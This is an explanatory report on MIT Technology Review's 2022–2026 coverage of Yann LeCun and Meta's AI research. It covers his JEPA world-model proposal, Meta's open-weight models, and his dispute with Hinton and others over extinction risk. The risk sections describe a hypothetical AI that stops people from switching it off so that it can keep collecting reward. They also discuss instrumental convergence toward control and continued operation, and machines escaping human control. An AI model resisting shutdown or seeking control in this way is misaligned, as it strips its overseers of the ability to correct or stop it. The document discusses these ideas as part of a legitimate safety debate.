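# MIT Technology Review's coverage of Yann LeCun and Meta's AI research, 2022 to 2026

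## The magazine's articles and the people in them

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who founded Facebook's artificial intelligence laboratory in 2013 and worked for the company, now Meta, until late 2025, when he left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. Between 2022 and 2026, MIT Technology Review published several articles about him and Meta's AI research. They cover his plan for machines that learn how the world works, his dismissal of the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, the AI models that Meta let other people download, and his departure. On the first two subjects, LeCun disagrees with much of his field, including the two scientists who shared its best-known prize with him.

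The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wholly owns the magazine. It was founded in 1899, MIT's alumni association published it for most of the following century, and it took roughly its present form after a relaunch in 1998. MIT Technology Review describes its coverage as independent of any influence, including MIT's. That ownership matters little here, since LeCun teaches at New York University. The magazine's conference business is perhaps more relevant, because it runs events where prominent researchers speak, and it advertises its access to them. MIT Sloan reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who became LeCun's chief opponent on the dangers of AI, repeated his warnings at one of these events, EmTech Digital, in May 2023. The magazine published a profile of him the same month.

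Three reporters wrote most of the coverage described here. Will Douglas Heaven, the senior editor for AI, has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London and previously worked at New Scientist, according to his biography on the magazine's site. He covered Meta's early language models, Hinton's change of mind and the wider debate about AI and human extinction. Melissa Heikkilä had covered AI policy at Politico and worked at The Economist, according to her biography on the site. She wrote about Meta's releases and its leaders' views on risk, partly in a weekly newsletter, The Algorithm. She worked at the magazine from May 2022 until she moved to the Financial Times in January 2025, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Caiwei Chen, the magazine's China reporter, interviewed LeCun after he left Meta.

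### LeCun, FAIR and Joelle Pineau

LeCun became known for his work on neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It receives a photograph, for example, as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. To train the network, engineers give it an example, measure how far its answer is from the right one, calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and make those changes. They repeat this, often many millions of times. They calculate the changes using back-propagation, a method on which Hinton did fundamental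 research.

In the late 1980s LeCun built the convolutional neural network, which suits images because it applies the same small set of weights to every patch of a picture. A network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) says the design is now used in phone cameras, medical scans and driver-assistance systems. After LeCun's early work, interest in neural networks faded. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, LeCun recalls how he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio tried to revive it about fifteen years ago and "rebranded" the networks as deep learning. The speech recognition field adopted the method within eighteen months of the first successful papers. The three men received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for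 their work on deep learning.

LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 to found its AI laboratory, FAIR, now short for Fundamental AI Research. He told Chen in the January 2026 interview that he directed FAIR for four or five years, rather hated the job, and spent his last seven years at Meta as a scientist who inspired and contributed to other people's projects. His title then was chief AI scientist. His account contradicts The Next Web's report that he ran the lab for twelve years. Throughout the period these articles cover, LeCun was Meta's most famous and most quotable researcher, but other people managed the research.

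Joelle Pineau was the most important of those people to the magazine's coverage. She is a Canadian computer scientist who led Meta's AI research. She was managing director at Meta AI in 2022, when the magazine quoted her on the company's first big release of a language model. Heaven's *Meta has built a massive new language AI* (2022) introduces her as a longtime advocate of transparency in the development of technology. She argued that Meta should release the model so that other researchers could scrutinise the work.

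### Language models, reinforcement learning and open weights

OPT-175B, the model Pineau was defending, was a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "the capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. To write, the program picks a likely entry, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training raises the probability of whatever came next in the real text. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a one-in-two chance and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Nobody has to label anything because the text already contains the right answers, and researchers call this self-supervised learning. LeCun had worked on the same idea for video for at least ten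 years before it succeeded with text, and he told Manyika that this success surprised him.

The word "large" in "large language model" has no settled meaning. When Meta AI (2022) announced OPT-175B, it reserved the term for systems with more than 100 billion parameters. That cut-off would exclude Llama 2, which Meta released a year later and whose biggest version has 70 billion.

A network that only continues text will not reliably follow instructions, so companies train it further. One way is to train it on good answers written by experts. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The hard part is working out which actions led to the score. In chess or Go, the result comes only at the end of the game, and the program has to work backwards to determine which moves contributed to it. The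 procedure is simpler with a language model, as LeCun explains it to Manyika. The model produces several answers, people rate them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more probable. If the answer is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a machine can check it instead of a person.

Training a model produces a file of parameters, and anyone who has that file can run the model without repeating the training. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets others download the file. People who download it can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on a smaller set of their own examples.

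LeCun, Meta and many journalists call such models "open source", but the magazine's own reporting gives reason for caution about the term. Anyone may use, study, modify and share open-source software without restriction, and the source code is enough to let them do so. An AI model has many more components. MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means* (2024) lists the trained model, the training data, the code that prepared the data and the code that governed the training, among others. Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that limits what people may do with the model, which is enough to fail the established definition of open-source software. Meta also didn't release the training data, but whether a model must include its data to count as open source is more contested. Zuzanna Warso of the nonprofit Open Future doubted that anyone can properly study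 a model without knowing what went into it. Roman Shaposhnik of the Apache Software Foundation noted that many developers were adapting Llama 2 anyway, and asked whether "ajar" might be the right word for it. The term "open-weight" avoids this dispute because it describes only what the developer released.

### The main articles

Heaven's report on OPT-175B came out in May 2022. *Yann LeCun has a bold new vision for the future of AI* (Heikkilä and Heaven, 2022) followed on 24 June and was the magazine's first long treatment of LeCun's own research programme. Heikkilä, who had joined the magazine only the month before, shares the byline with Heaven, though people often credit it to Heaven alone. The article appeared three days before the date on LeCun's paper at OpenReview, a site where researchers post and discuss their work. Meta had already outlined the ideas publicly at its own event in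 February, in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). The reporters did more than repeat the company's account, since their standfirst describes LeCun as raising as many questions as he answers.

In November 2022 Meta put a demonstration of Galactica, a language model meant to help scientists, online and took it down after three days of intense criticism. *Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online* (2022) blamed the company's "hubris". Less than two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and language models became widely discussed.

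Two articles from June 2023 are easy to confuse because they shared a heading. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023), Heaven asked why so many scientists and executives had begun to warn of human extinction. Heikkilä's newsletter of 19 June 2023 was emailed under the same heading and opened by recommending Heaven's feature, but it was about Meta. Its title on the web is *Meta’s AI leaders want you to know fears over AI existential risk are “ridiculous”*. On 20 June, Williams (2023) used the heading again to present Heaven's feature in The Download, the magazine's daily newsletter.

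Heikkilä reported on Llama 2 in July 2023. Meta released the model free for commercial use on 18 July, under what Axios called a customised, partial open-source licence (*Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use*, 2023).

| Date | Author | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Heaven | News report | Meta gives researchers access to OPT-175B |
| 24 June 2022 | Heikkilä and Heaven | Feature | LeCun's proposal for machines that learn a model of the world |
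| 18 November 2022 | Heaven | News report | Meta withdraws the public demonstration of Galactica |
| May 2023 | Heaven | Profile, from an interview | Hinton's new fear of the technology he helped to build |
| June 2023 | Heaven | Feature | Why talk of extinction spread, and who rejects it |
| 19 June 2023 | Heikkilä | Newsletter | Meta's AI leaders on existential risk |
| July 2023 | Heikkilä | News report | Meta releases Llama 2 |
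| January 2026 | Chen | Interview | LeCun on AMI Labs, Meta and the limits of language models |

### What interviews and event reports can establish

Half of these pieces rest mainly on what one person or company told a reporter. Such statements are good evidence of what the speaker was prepared to defend in public on a given date. In Heaven's profile, for example, Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, a passage that Fortune (2023) was quoting by 4 May. An interview cannot settle whether he was right to switch.

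Chen's interview with LeCun calls for more care. The magazine edited both questions and answers for clarity and brevity, so the exact wording is weak evidence of what was said. LeCun was well placed to give some of the information, such as the appointment of Alex LeBrun, a former colleague at Meta, as chief executive of AMI Labs. Other answers are contestable judgements about rivals, such as his claim that absolutely nobody knows how to make humanoid robots intelligent enough to be useful. The interview includes no reply from anyone who builds them. He also had a company to promote, and its appeal to investors depends on the claim that language models will fall short. He had held that opinion for years before he had a company, which suggests that he is sincere but not that he is correct. He founded FAIR, so he was judging his own laboratory when he said that it did extremely well at research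 and that Meta did less well at turning the research into products.

Readers can also count one remark from a company event several times. On 13 June 2023 Meta held an event in Paris to show its work to journalists. Kahn reported from it for Fortune in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (2023). LeCun told the BBC there that the idea of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* (2023). The phrase appeared the following week in Heaven's feature, and Heikkilä's newsletter repeated the same message from Meta. A reader who saw it in all of these places might mistake one man's opinion, given on one occasion, for a widely held view.

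Heikkilä's newsletter establishes that Meta's position differed from its competitors'. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were warning of extreme risks and closing their models to outside scrutiny, while Meta was "going the other way". The newsletter is weaker evidence of Meta's reasons. Meta planned to give its models away, so it had an obvious commercial reason to play down their dangers, and its own press event was unlikely to reveal how much that reason mattered. The newsletter form also leaves less room for the other side. Heikkilä writes briefly and in the first person, and mixes reporting with her reactions to a "really weird time in AI".

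Heaven's feature is more useful to the reader because it quotes people who disagree. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised a public statement on extinction, explains why the statement uses the word "extinction". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, replies that there is no more evidence for the danger now than there was in 1950. Even so, a feature of this kind offers only a sample of opinion, drawn from the people the reporter chose to call.

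## LeCun's world-model proposal against larger language models

Heikkilä and Heaven reported in June 2022 that LeCun had been training neural networks to predict what happens next in video clips. He hoped they would learn common sense this way, such as the fact that objects still exist when they go out of view. The networks had to produce each future frame pixel by pixel, and about a year and a half before the article he concluded that this was too hard. In his example, anyone who sees a hand let go of a pen knows that it will fall but not exactly where it will end up, and a network that must fill in every pixel needs the exact position.

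LeCun's new plan centred on a network that predicts only the features of a scene that matter for the task. A second network, the configurator, would decide how much detail the task requires and adjust the rest of the system. LeCun told the reporters that he had an early version of the first network, which could recognise objects, and that he was now training it to make predictions. He was convinced that the system needed something like the configurator, but he admitted that he did not know how to build or train it.

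Two other researchers welcomed the proposal, though neither vouched that it would work. Bengio said that LeCun had talked about many of the ideas for some time, that he was asking the right questions, and that it was risky to publish a document with so few answers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute was glad to see a new approach come out of deep learning. She agreed that language models lack memory and internal models of the world, but thought LeCun's design was unlikely to reach human-level intelligence soon.

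### Six modules and a search for the cheapest plan

LeCun's paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), divides the system into the six modules of Meta AI's outline. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts how the state will change, by itself or after a series of actions. The actor proposes those actions. The cost module gives each predicted state a single number for how bad it is. Part of that number comes from rules that training cannot alter, such as a penalty for damage to the machine, and part from a trainable "critic" that estimates future costs. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. The configurator sets up the perception, world model, cost and actor modules for each task.

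To plan, the system looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where s_t = P(s_{t−1}, a_t).

Here s₀ is the present state, P is the world model's prediction and C is the cost. The actor starts with a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total. It adjusts the actions to lower the total, then repeats the process. The arithmetic is the same as in training, but the system adjusts the actions and keeps the weights fixed. The machine then carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Engineers have long used this procedure, called model predictive control, with equations written by hand, but LeCun wanted the machine to learn the equations.

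Planning further ahead requires predicting in less detail. Meta AI gives the example of a cook making crêpes. Nobody can predict the cook's hand movements to the millisecond for more than a moment, but it is easy to predict that the cook will fetch milk and eggs, mix them and pour the batter. LeCun therefore proposed stacking world models, so that each step of a coarse plan becomes a goal for the more detailed planner below. Meta AI acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to train the critic or the configurator, or how to use the memory.

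### The falling pen and the danger of collapse

Suppose the pen lands at −1 or +1 with equal chance, and training penalises the square of the error. If the network predicts g, the expected penalty is ½(g − 1)² + ½(g + 1)² = g² + 1. This is lowest, at 1, when the network predicts 0, where the pen never lands. Predicting +1, a place where the pen can land, gives a penalty of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. In a video, the same arithmetic produces a blurred frame that averages the possible futures.

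LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a representation of what comes next, meaning a list of numbers that keeps some features of the input and drops others. If x is the first part of a video and y is the next part, training minimises

D( P(E(x), z), E(y) ).

The encoder E turns each part into a representation, the predictor P predicts the second representation from the first, and D measures the distance between the predicted and actual representations. The optional variable z represents whatever x doesn't determine, and changing it gives different plausible predictions. If the encoder keeps only "on the floor", both landing places have the same representation, and the error falls from 1 to 0.

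The error is also 0 if the encoder gives every scene the same representation. Researchers call this collapse, and the formula above does not prevent it. VICReg, a remedy described in Meta AI's outline, adds a penalty whenever the variance of any number in the representation falls below a threshold. Suppose half the clips end with the pen on the floor and half with it still in the hand, and the opening frames show which will happen. An encoder that always outputs 1 has a variance of 0, so VICReg penalises it. An encoder that records where the pen lands has enough variance, but the predictor cannot predict its output. An encoder that outputs 2 for "floor" and 0 for "hand" has a variance of 1 and no prediction error, so training favours it. VICReg also pushes the numbers in the representation to be independent of one another, because otherwise the encoder could fill it with copies of one fact.

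Another remedy, used by the system described in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), is to freeze the target encoder, which then cannot collapse because it never changes. None of these methods ensures that the encoder keeps the relevant information. The colour of the wall behind the pen varies between clips but is perfectly predictable within each one, so an encoder that recorded only the wall would satisfy both conditions. In the 2022 design, the configurator was supposed to pick out what was relevant, but LeCun could not build that part.

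The pen example is also a weak argument against language models, because a language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each instead of settling on one guess. LeCun accepts this, and his slides for a Harvard talk (2024) state that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data. The argument has weakened even for video, since a generator can draw one possible future at random instead of averaging them all. The remaining complaint is that such models use computation on detail and can still get the physics wrong. *WorldBench* (2026) supports the point about physics. In its tests, video models tended to show a ball following a convincing curve but with the wrong acceleration due to gravity.

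### The case for the approaches LeCun rejected

In the 2022 article, LeCun dismissed the two main routes to general AI, larger language models and reinforcement learning. The case for larger language models is stronger than the phrase "predicting the next word" suggests. People have written down much of what they know about the world, including what happens when someone drops a pen. A network that predicts the next line of a physics solution or a repair manual will make fewer errors if it can work out what follows from what. If a world model reduces those errors, training can produce one inside the network without anyone designing it.

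LeCun replies that text leaves too much out. Bada (2026) reports in *Le niveau d'un enfant de 4 ans* that LeCun calculates a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as all the text on the internet contains. But the comparison counts only volume, and vision is much more repetitive than text because successive moments are mostly alike. The comparison shows that language models trained on text leave a large source of data unused, but it doesn't show how much of that data a machine needs.

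David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing program AlphaZero, called LeCun's proposal exciting but disagreed with his dismissal of reinforcement learning. LeCun objects that the method needs far too many trials. This is a serious problem for a robot that takes a minute over each attempt and may break something, but it matters much less where a computer can run and score the trials itself, as in chess, programming or formal mathematics. Reinforcement learning can also use world models. MuZero, a later DeepMind program that Silver worked on, learned a model of each game and planned with it. The model had to predict only what mattered for choosing good moves, so training on the reward selected the relevant features, a task LeCun had left to the configurator.

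Natasha Jaques, then at Google Brain, found it odd that the proposal left out language. People can learn that a pan is hot by being told, without burning themselves, and she asked how LeCun's world model would learn this way. (Abhishek Gupta's objection was about who would control such a system.) Researchers have since combined LeCun's approach with language models in several ways. *ER-JEPA* (2026) describes VL-JEPA, which predicts representations of text from images and language, and LLM-JEPA, which adds a JEPA objective to ordinary next-word training. These hybrids show that a JEPA can handle language, but to answer Jaques's question, a system would also have to hear "the pan is hot" and then plan a different arm movement.

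### What JEPAs have done so far

Meta's largest published test of the idea on video is V-JEPA 2. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and trained the network to predict the representations of the hidden patches:

minimise ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁.

x is the clip with patches missing, y is the full clip and Δ marks where the gaps are. The vertical bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. To help prevent collapse, the target encoder Ē is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of E, and "sg" (stop-gradient) keeps training from adjusting the target to make it easier to predict.

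The encoder was good at recognising movement. With a small classifier added, it identified 77.3% of actions correctly on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. On a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7 on a measure of how often the right action is among five guesses, a 44% relative improvement on the previous best. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a predictor that also takes a robot's actions as input, using less than 62 hours of robot video. The resulting system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, and the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects. The system planned by predicting the outcomes of actions, much as the 2022 paper described. But people supplied the goals as images, including the intermediate ones, so the robot did not break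 a long task into steps by itself.

V-JEPA 2 is also weak evidence that LeCun's approach can learn as efficiently as a child. A four-year-old has lived about 35,000 hours, including sleep, and the encoder was trained on at least 28 times as many hours of video. More data, a larger network, longer training and higher resolution each improved its results, so LeCun's approach benefits from scale too.

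Two preprints from late May 2026 examined whether such representations are good enough to plan with. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) called them the "first rigorous public signal" on the science behind AMI Labs, but LeCun co-authored both, so they are not an independent check.

The first preprint, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), studies a version of JEPA that prevents collapse by pushing its representations towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A camera filming a robot arm with two joints, for example, records thousands of pixels, but two angles determine the picture, and recovering those angles would help a planner. The preprint proves that the method recovers such hidden variables, up to a rotation, if they are Gaussian and change in a simple random way. It works because distortion makes a feature harder to predict.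 If a variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value a moment later, the corresponding quadratic feature has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and the cubic one about 0.73. Training favours the most predictable features, which are the undistorted ones.

A second theorem shows that, within the class of worlds they considered, only Gaussian variables carry this guarantee. This limitation mattered in their experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm. When the arm's angles varied in the required random way, the angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the representation. With movements recorded from a controller trained to reach targets, the angles never explained more than half, though at the best setting both could still be read off fairly well. A robot doing useful work also moves purposefully, so its data violates the assumption. The theorems also leave out the effects of actions.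 *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) extends the theory to include them and recovers the separate causes behind what a system observes, under its own assumptions.

The second preprint, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to LeCun. It compares several systems on Push-T, a simulated task in which the machine pushes a T-shaped block into position. LeWorldModel, a JEPA, succeeded 94% of the time under familiar conditions. On a second task, moving a cube, it managed 72%, while a program that imitates expert actions managed 84%. In a further test, which varied the appearance of Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8% of the time with nothing altered, 12% when the pusher had a different colour and 6% when the background did. In his January 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, LeCun complained that today's robots generalise badly when their surroundings change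 a little, and these results suggest that JEPAs have the same weakness.

The third result concerns text. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, posted on 29 October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a small JEPA to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same web image. They then measured its agreement with DINOv2, a vision model trained separately. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten nearest images according to DINOv2 and the ten nearest captions according to the text model, and measured the overlap. The JEPA, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154, and a next-word model of the JEPA's size, trained on the same texts, scored 0.111. Chance is about 0.01.

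*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reported the claim that the small model forms a better picture of the world than the large one. That claim goes beyond the measurement, which was of agreement with a vision model, not of reasoning or planning. Even at the best score, fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. A captioning system that combines a vision model with a language model wrote most of the training texts. One of four training runs scored only 0.121, although the average of all four, 0.168, still beat every language model in the comparison. Those language models were also well behind the strongest of late 2026.

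A mathematical result in the same study may matter more to the argument. If h is the representation of the text so far and w_y that of the next word, the usual loss of a language model is

−h·w_y + log Σ_v exp(h·w_v).

The first term trains prediction by rewarding a match between the text and the word that follows it. The second, a sum over the whole vocabulary, prevents collapse by penalising a match with every word at once. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that next-word prediction has the form of a JEPA but pairs the wrong things, using the beginning of a document and its continuation instead of two descriptions of one scene. If they are right, language models and JEPAs are more similar in kind than LeCun's public remarks suggest, and much of the disagreement is about which data to pair.

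### What language models have done, and what would settle the dispute

LeCun told MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that language models cannot truly reason or plan, because they have no world model and "can't predict the consequences of their actions." *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) gave some evidence for this, finding clear limits in how well models that combine language with vision perceive and predict physical events. But two other results that were already public when he spoke are harder to reconcile with his claim.

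In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. If finding such proofs does not qualify, it is difficult to say what "truly reason" means. LeCun can fairly answer that mathematics suits language models unusually well, because it is made of discrete symbols and often allows a machine to check the answer. That defends his claim about the physical world, but not the general claim that language models cannot reason.

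The other result is about acting, though only in a video game. In *Voyager* (2023), Guanzhi Wang and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building tools. The model chose its own goals, wrote short programs to control a character, corrected them when they failed and stored the ones that worked. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as the best earlier method. A system that cannot predict the consequences of its actions should not do this well. Still, the model received the state of the game as text rather than images, and a failed attempt in Minecraft does far less harm than one in a kitchen. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a JEPA, so the result does not show which approach is better.

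LeCun also said in January that the newest systems are no longer pure language models. He described them as language models plus perception systems and code that solves particular problems, with the language model as a kind of orchestrator. This description is reasonable, but it makes his forecast harder to test, because he can blame the language model for a system's failures and credit the other parts for its successes. In January he predicted that human-level AI would come, though not within two years, and that it would not be built on language models. A human-level system with a language model as its orchestrator would count against that forecast. By the end of November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported him as saying that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence. The January forecast is the better one to judge him by, because developers already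 train leading models on images as well, which makes the November claim much safer.

A robot built around a language model, with no separately trained world model, would be strong evidence against LeCun's position if it could do long, unfamiliar chores in homes it had never seen, without human demonstrations of each chore. The case for larger language models would be much weaker if a JEPA planner, given the same robot data and computing power, clearly beat the best language models on such chores and its lead did not shrink when the next, larger models arrived.

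## LeCun's dismissal of extinction risk and the replies to it

The magazine covered LeCun's disagreement with Hinton about the dangers of AI in May 2023, in Heaven's profile of Hinton. Hinton had just left Google after more than a decade so that he could speak freely. OpenAI's GPT-4 had changed his mind about how well neural networks learn. The largest language models had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. Hinton concluded that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. He expected machines to start setting their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a task they have been given. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* describes one way this could go wrong, in which a machine trained to maximise rewards stops people from switching it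 off so that it can collect more reward.

LeCun told Heaven that intelligent machines would bring a new renaissance. He completely disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate humans, let alone destroy them, simply because they were smarter. Bengio's position was between LeCun's and Hinton's. He had heard no solid argument ruling out risks as large as Hinton feared, but thought excessive fear could be paralysing. Bengio had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. AI Business reported that LeCun did not sign it and tweeted that he disagreed with its premise.

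At the Paris event the following month, LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Heikkilä reported that he also made fun of the paper-clip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that harms people because its only goal is to make paper clips. Pineau called the whole conversation "unhinged". LeCun and Pineau made several different arguments, some much better than others.

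### The wish to dominate, and how much time is left

LeCun's most frequent argument is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He says the smartest people are rarely the ones in charge. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he added that humans evolved to seek influence because they are a social species with hierarchies, whereas orangutans are not social and have no use for such a drive. The interviewer replied that this was why humans, not orangutans, were the dominant species. LeCun answered that people would set the goals of AI systems and had no reason to include domination, since nobody would buy such a product.

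This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine will become power-hungry just by becoming clever. It does not answer the example of the machine that resists being switched off. That machine has no wish to dominate anyone, but staying on helps it reach some other goal. Control, resources and continued operation are useful for almost any purpose, so systems with very different goals may all seek them, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

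LeCun also says that human-level AI is not close. In the slides for his MIT talk *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2023) put it "years to decades" away and expected AI at the level of a cat or a dog to come first. He has since given shorter estimates. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports him as saying that it could arrive within five to ten years. In his conversation with Manyika, he said there was no question that machines would one day match humans in all domains. His timeline therefore affects how urgent the problem is, and five to ten years may be short if the problem is hard.

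His better point about time is that progress will be gradual, with engineers building a long series of systems, each a little more powerful than the last, and improving the safeguards as they go. He told TIME that nobody would switch on a gigantic computer that takes over the world a minute later. If he is right, serious faults should show up first in systems too weak to do irreparable damage. But developers must notice those faults and correct their causes before the next system arrives.

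### Pineau's infinite cost

People usually compare risks by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the harm it would do. Pineau told Heikkilä that those who worry about extinction in effect treat its harm as infinite, and that this makes rational discussion of any other outcome impossible.

She is right that if the cost is infinite, the expected cost is infinite for every probability above zero. A one-in-ten chance of extinction then counts the same as a one-in-a-billion chance, and a safety measure that reduced the first to the second would appear to achieve nothing. Every other harm, however certain, would be negligible by comparison.

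Extinction can be worth worrying about even if the harm is finite. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of them amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Because that number is finite, a government could compare a measure that lowered the chance by a tenth, preventing 800,000 expected deaths, with a health programme that was certain to save 100,000 people. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be 8 deaths, and the health programme would clearly be the better choice. Counting the people who would otherwise be born later makes the harm larger, but it stays finite if their number is finite.

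So the argument depends on the probability, and neither Pineau nor LeCun gave one in the newsletter. The 1 in 1,000 above is only an illustration, and nobody can reliably measure the true figure. The best-known public warning, the Center for AI Safety's statement quoted in Heaven's June 2023 feature, calls for extinction risk to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. That request makes sense only if the risks can be compared, so it doesn't rely on infinity either.

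Pineau also complained that talk of extinction leaves little attention for the harm AI is already doing. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data and Society told Heaven much the same, and Heaven gives discriminatory hiring and misinformation as examples. Pineau and Burrell could be right even if the danger of extinction is real, since regulators have limited time. That is a reason for regulators to divide their attention sensibly, which again requires some estimate of each risk.

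### Who gains from the warnings

LeCun and Pineau also questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. LeCun told Heikkilä that because OpenAI was ahead, its best move was to "slam the door behind you" by encouraging rules that would hold back its rivals. Two of the sceptics in Heaven's feature gave related explanations. Burrell suspected that the threat of real regulation had pushed people to take a position, because a hypothetical catastrophe lets regulators feel heard without interfering with business. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said that frightening people is a good way to convince them that your product is powerful.

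These explanations are plausible for a chief executive such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who signed the statement. They fit Hinton and Bengio poorly, since Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak and Bengio worked at a university. A motive can explain why someone gives a warning, but it does not show whether the warning is true. Likewise, Meta's commercial interest in playing down the danger does not show whether LeCun is right.

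LeCun's own account of the motives behind the warnings has changed. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the warnings by Altman and by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He also called Amodei "deluded" and said that some people in AI laboratories suffer from paranoia. Bad marketing can still be useful to a lobbyist, but someone who is deluded believes what he says, so the charge of a calculated manoeuvre no longer fits Amodei.

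### Vold's three premises

The clearest account of the opposing case in Heaven's feature comes from Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who signed the statement. In a 2017 paper, she set out three premises: humans may build a machine that can outsmart every other intelligence, they may be unable to control it, and it may do things they do not want. Together, these imply that people could build a machine they cannot stop from doing things they do not want, including wiping them out.

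Each premise of the argument is about what is possible, so the argument can show only that extinction is possible, not how likely it is. Even that conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because things that are possible separately may not be possible together. A coin can land heads or tails, for example, but not both at once. To close this gap, someone has to describe a single machine that is superintelligent, out of control and harmful. LeCun accepts the first premise but rejects the combined scenario because he thinks that whoever builds a superintelligent machine will also build in the means of controlling it.

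Vold concedes that arguments about unprecedented events must be theoretical, and that estimates of their timing are subjective and cannot be checked against experience. Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation thinks this makes belief in extinction risk closer to religious faith than to science. Her objection applies equally to anyone who claims to know that disaster is coming and anyone who claims to know that it is not, because one would expect a lack of precedent in either case. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory, was more cautious. In 2015 he had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2023 he told Heaven he was keeping an open mind, though he still struggled to see how AI could lead to extinction.

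Some of the dangers in the feature do not involve a superintelligent machine. Russell and Andrew Critch, both at the University of California, Berkeley, list self-running industries that pursue harmful economic ends, and states that build weapons with AI. LeCun's remarks about domination don't address the second danger, because the wish to dominate comes from people. His answer to TIME was that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with the better systems acting like police. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs would not have if everyone could download powerful models. LeCun's answer also assumes that the good side knows how to make its own AI do what it wants.

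### Goals built into the cost module

Abhishek Gupta, the founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, had raised that problem in the magazine in June 2022. He objected that LeCun's proposal did not explain how anyone would control the motives of the machine it described. LeCun's answer lies in the fixed part of the cost module. In the 2023 slides he divides the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and unchangeable guardrail objectives. The system then looks for the actions that minimise

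J(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T),

where J is the task cost of the final state and G is the guardrail cost, which applies at every step on the way.

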